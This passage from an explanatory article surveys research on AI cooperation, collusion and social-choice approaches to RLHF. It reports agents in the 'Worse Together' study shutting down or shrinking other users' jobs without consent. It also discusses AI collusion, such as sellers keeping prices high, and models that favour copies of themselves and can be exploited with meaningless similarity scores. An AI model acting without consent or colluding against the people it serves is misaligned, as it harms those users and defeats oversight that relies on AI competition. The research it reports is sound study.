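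Either answer generally leads to good decisions if the AI has the right decision theory. Counting the situations equally works with causal decision theory, and starting from the coin works with evidential decision theory. Designers therefore can't choose how an AI forms beliefs separately from how it makes decisions. Even the right pairing can fail, since Conitzer showed in 2015 that agents following evidential decision theory can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

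### Bad equilibria and collusion

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in both repeated games and program games. Conitzer and Oesterheld noted that standard learning algorithms ended up defecting in experiments with both kinds of game. Players who want to cooperate can also fail if they aim for incompatible arrangements, each slightly favouring the player who seeks it. Conitzer and Oesterheld described the choice among equilibria as an understudied problem and did not solve it.

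In practice, agents also rarely see each other's full code. A company may let others query its model without revealing how it works. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in which programs sustained more cooperation when they could learn more about each other.

Cooperation between agents is not always good for others. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledged that people usually want firms to compete on price, and that some proposals for AI safety rely on AIs competing with each other. A method that helps two funds fight global warming could also help two sellers keep prices high. The Prisoner's Dilemma models both cases the same way, because its payoffs leave out everyone except the two players.

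### Tests on language models

Researchers can now check whether language models behave as the theory predicts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Conitzer helped supervise, tested six models on four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. When the games were not repeated, all but the oldest model defected almost every time, partly because each model was instructed to maximise its own points.

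Tewolde and colleagues then tried several ways to encourage cooperation. They scaled the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated:

| Change to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Players see a record of past behaviour and meet new partners | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Players meet the same partners repeatedly | 0.59 |
| A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
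| Players can sign contracts with payments | 0.80 |

They also simulated users who gradually switched to more successful models. Repetition, mediation and contracts then all brought the result to 0.99 or higher. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents also tended to cooperate over several rounds when the game allowed both to gain. Single-round results therefore understate how much agents cooperate when they will meet again.

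In the FOCAL study *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested the argument about copies by telling nine models how similar each was to its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all above that. Some models also responded to scores that were random noise, so an opponent could exploit them with a meaningless number.

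These experiments use short, abstract games. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated more realistic work, in which several users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. It compared one AI agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. Teams whose agents could message each other did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team. In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

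This supports Conitzer's view that aligning each AI separately is not enough, but the Prisoner's Dilemma explains only part of the result. As the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often completed checkout before a message with the request reached them. These look more like failures of attention and organisation than selfish choices. Some agents did shut down or shrink other users' jobs without consent, but the group usually did better when they did.

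Simple changes helped. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed, this time blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Like the contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*, the checkout block changes the rules rather than the agents, so it is closer to mechanism design than to redesigning the players. But imposing such a rule requires someone in charge of the shared system, and agents that meet on their own may have nobody in that position.

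## Aligning language models with people who disagree

Companies train language models on the judgments of many people, who often disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them. The paper drew on discussions at a workshop on the subject in Berkeley, California, in December 2023.

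The position paper had twelve authors. Conitzer and Emanuel Tewolde came from FOCAL. Rachel Freedman, the lead author of the kidney exchange study, and Stuart Russell were computer scientists at Berkeley. Four were philosophers: Wesley Holliday and Milan Mossé at Berkeley, Eric Pacuit at Maryland and Bob Jacobs at Ghent. William Zwicker was a mathematician, and Jobst Heitzig worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Nathan Lambert came from the Allen Institute for AI and Hailey Schoelkopf from EleutherAI, both of which build open language models.

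### RLHF as a voting rule

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one that better meets a criterion such as helpfulness. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

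The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which also produced the scores in the kidney exchange study. Under this model, each answer has one true score, and disagreement is random error. That makes sense if raters want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. If they have different values, the scores are a compromise between those values, and the developers have unintentionally adopted a voting rule.

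In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that with enough comparisons, and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the scores rank answers as the Borda rule would, much as the kidney scores did with patients. Conitzer had already linked statistical fitting to voting. He and Sandholm showed in 2005 that any voting rule based on scores also gives the best statistical estimate under some assumption about how voters err, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

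The choice of rule can decide the result. The position paper gives an example with 23 people and three options, which could be three answers to a prompt:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda rule, C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places with six. Four of C's supporters prefer A and two prefer B, so A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here: A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A last.

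Each option wins under one of the three rules. If the raters compared every pair equally often, RLHF would favour C, which has the fewest first places. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule rewards broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. They also report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model. This amounts to ranking answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which gives a three-way tie in the example.

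### Whose feedback, and in what form

Conitzer and colleagues wrote that developers would ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system affects. Since they cannot ask everyone, they could choose a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They could also let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone else. In practice, researchers had recruited raters through Mechanical Turk and similar services.

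The sample of judgments must also be large enough that a result that suits it will suit the population. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, showed that developers need more judgments for a more flexible model. A larger sample does not settle disagreements, however, and Qiu proved versions of Arrow's theorem for this setting.

Feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. Comments in a text box meet the first two criteria, but the training methods of 2024 could not use them directly. Asking people to sort answers alphabetically would be easy and produce usable data, but reveal nothing about their values. Conitzer and colleagues suggested letting people choose their own feedback format and using a language model to turn their comments into ratings.

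Developers must also choose between building one system and building several. Different countries or communities could have their own AI systems, just as a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up. But this might divide people unnecessarily, and it does not suit a government that needs one system for all its citizens. The systems might also come into conflict, a problem FOCAL studies. Conitzer and colleagues thought it might be best to avoid creating AIs with competing goals, if possible.

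### Making the vote explicit

The paper's main proposal is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), which adds an explicit step for combining preferences. In one version, a jury of n people ranks the possible answers to a prompt, and the developers combine the rankings:

R = F(R_1, ..., R_n)

Here R_1 is the first juror's ranking, R_n is the last juror's, and F is a voting rule such as Borda or ranked pairs. The developers then train the reward model on the collective ranking, R, rather than on one person's ranking, as in ordinary RLHF.

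The other version combines ratings instead of rankings, and it predicts most of them:

ϱ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f_1, y), ..., ψ(x, f_N, y))

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. Each of f_1 to f_N lists the relevant characteristics of one person, and together these N people represent everyone the system affects. The model ψ predicts how a person with those characteristics would rate the answer. W combines the N predictions into a single rating, for example by taking their mean or median. The result, ϱ(x, y), is the reward that the language model learns to maximise.

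A jury gives real judgments, but developers need several people for every prompt. Predicted ratings are cheaper and can correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters. If a tenth of the raters are over 60 but a third of the users are, developers can choose the N people so that a third are over 60. The method depends on good predictions, though. The kidney studies suggest that these are hard to make even from a person's own answers, and they are probably much harder to make from general characteristics such as age.

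Conitzer and colleagues also described a more radical option that drops this training. For each question, the system would generate many answers, simulate how representative people would vote on them, and return the winner.

### Near-duplicates and exaggerated ratings

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by many conditions, and the position paper discusses which of them matter for AI. One condition, independence of clones, requires that adding a near-copy of an option never changes whether another option wins, or which one does. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and each gets 26% of the first-place votes. Under plurality voting, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48%.

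A chatbot can easily produce the same answer in slightly different words, and such near-duplicates can change the winner under the Borda rule. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. The developers then add a paraphrase of Y that everyone likes slightly less than Y. The 60 now rank X first, Y second and the paraphrase last, while the other 40 rank Y first, the paraphrase second and X last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, X gets 120 points and Y gets 140, so Y wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Under RLHF, the number of times a model rephrases an answer can therefore affect which answer the training favors.

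Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy, proposed by Ariel Procaccia and two colleagues in 2025, that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

Raters may also exaggerate. Suppose two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. By giving a 0 instead, the third rater can pull the mean down to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median is 6 either way, because it is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences like these. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority objects. It would still be 6 if the third rater honestly gave a 0 because the answer would do them serious harm.

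### Two objections

One objection is that an AI trained on diverse feedback will behave inconsistently. Majority preferences can form a cycle, as they do among the 23 people above. Majorities on different questions can also contradict each other. Suppose one person wants a chatbot to give both medical and legal advice, another wants only medical advice, and a third wants only legal advice. A majority wants medical advice and a majority wants legal advice, but only one person wants both.

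Conitzer and colleagues replied that social choice theory also provides tools to prevent such problems. The ranked pairs method, for example, turns a cycle into a consistent ranking. This is a reasonable reply for a single prompt, especially since the same disagreements exist in ordinary RLHF, which merely hides them. But such tools do not ensure that answers to related prompts are consistent with each other, and developers still have to choose among several consistent rankings.

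In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) questioned whether preferences are the right input for alignment. Raters in RLHF typically do not say what they want for themselves. They judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, and most of them may be bad at noticing some violations, such as antisemitic tropes. A majority can also want something it has no right to. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that generated copyrighted stories, but there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that each AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards.

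The two sides are closer than they seem, because people will also disagree about the standards and will need some way to settle on them. The position paper also discusses treating ethical principles as the voters, and whether every rater should count equally. But the copyright example is a difficulty for social choice, because someone has to decide who gets a veto before any voting starts.

### What later work found

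Ge, Halpern and colleagues had already begun similar work in September 2023, three months before the workshop. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model can violate Arrow's unanimity condition by scoring one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first, which the Borda rule never does. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons may put the unanimous pair in the wrong order.

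Ge and colleagues proved this for the standard way of fitting the weights and for a broad class of alternatives. They also designed a rule that always respects unanimity. When majority preferences form a consistent ranking that the model can represent, their rule returns that ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates these two conditions less often than the standard method. Real reward models are usually more flexible than a weighted sum with fixed features, but Halpern and colleagues report that unanimity also fails for some richer models. They acknowledge that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice.

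Gölz and colleagues asked instead how much people, on average, value the answers they get. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers, but little about how strongly. Suppose 19% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the first group picks B 1% of the time, the second group picks A 39% of the time, because the gap in value is smaller for them. A and B then each win about half the comparisons, even though A's average value is 0.19 and B's is only 0.08.

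They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. With the same 1% error rate and many possible answers, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.34. For RLHF, their upper bound works out to about 5.5 if the language model can change freely. In practice the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, and the distortion can then be much larger. These are worst cases, so the usual loss may be far smaller.

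An existing alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the 2.34. It trains the model, without scores, to give answers that, on average, win at least half their comparisons with any other model's answers. If no single answer can do this, the model varies its answers. In the example with 23 people, a model free to change would give B seven times out of eleven, A three times and C, the favourite under RLHF, once.

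A language model can serve people well on average and still leave some of them badly off. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between language-model answers. Both RLHF and maximising average welfare would have left some of these people worse off than a model that picked answers at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented severe harm but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for this reduction.

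Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a strategy-proof method, which settles each question the way a randomly chosen person would. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule out this method, because it uses chance. In the worst case, the method can lose nearly all the achievable welfare, but the losses were limited in four real datasets, including one on kidney allocation. Under the researchers' assumptions, RLHF becomes strategy-proof as raters' choices become free of error. Dishonest feedback may therefore be less of a threat when raters compare answers than when they score them.

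AI companies do not seem to have adopted RLCHF for their main models. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues still called RLHF the standard approach for frontier models and wrote that it "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine preferences. The nearest thing to adoption is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used public input to write principles for a language model. But it predates the position paper, which cites it as more principled than letting researchers choose the principles.

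### Advice that attackers can read

Combining preferences makes sense when everyone's preferences deserve some weight. When one person wants to harm another, an AI should help only one of them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version of the theorem that Conitzer states informally in his slides. In the paper's model, an AI advises a defender and an attacker who have directly opposed interests, and both can read the advice.

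In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players each search one place. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only one player, the defender, where the treasure is, she always finds it and has to share it half the time, so she averages 3/4. If the AI tells both players, they go to the same place and each gets 1/2, so the advice does not help her.

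Public advice can still help the defender if the AI chooses carefully what to reveal. In another example with four equally likely situations, knowing the situation benefits only the defender in two and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI reveals only the first two, the defender's average rises from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas it stays at 1/2 if the AI reveals everything.

The main theorem is about players who know all the facts but may lack the computing power to find their best strategy. It shows that an AI cannot meet all three of these conditions:

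- In every game, the defender learns enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker does not learn enough to work out his.
- The advice is the same for both players, and both can understand it.

The conditions conflict because the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's. Mattsson and colleagues show this with a defender who divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker strikes one target with half the defender's total strength, and the stronger side wins. A coin toss settles a tie on the left, while the defender wins a tie on the right. The attacker should strike left two-thirds of the time if the defender can divide her resources exactly in half, and half the time if she cannot. With many resources, it can be very hard to work out whether an equal division exists. But once the AI publishes the defender's best strategy, the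 attacker can check whether it includes an equal division.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and that the AI cannot tell the two apart. It also assumes that one player's gain is always the other's loss, which is often untrue in real conflicts. It implies that the attacker will be able to play his best strategy too, but not that the advice is useless to the defender.

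When the players' interests are not directly opposed, even a well-meaning AI can make things worse. Suppose an attacker doesn't know whether the defender is strong or weak, and therefore risks only a minor attack. An AI that wants to help will tell him whenever the defender is strong, because this deters him. But he can then infer from the AI's silence that she is weak, and he launches a major attack. In the paper's example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

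Developers can avoid the main theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. They can screen users, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done by initially offering some of their most advanced models only to approved organisations. The AI could ask questions that a real defender could answer more easily than an attacker, though a patient attacker might learn to pass as a defender. It could also give everyone less precise advice, but competition discourages companies from making their products less useful.
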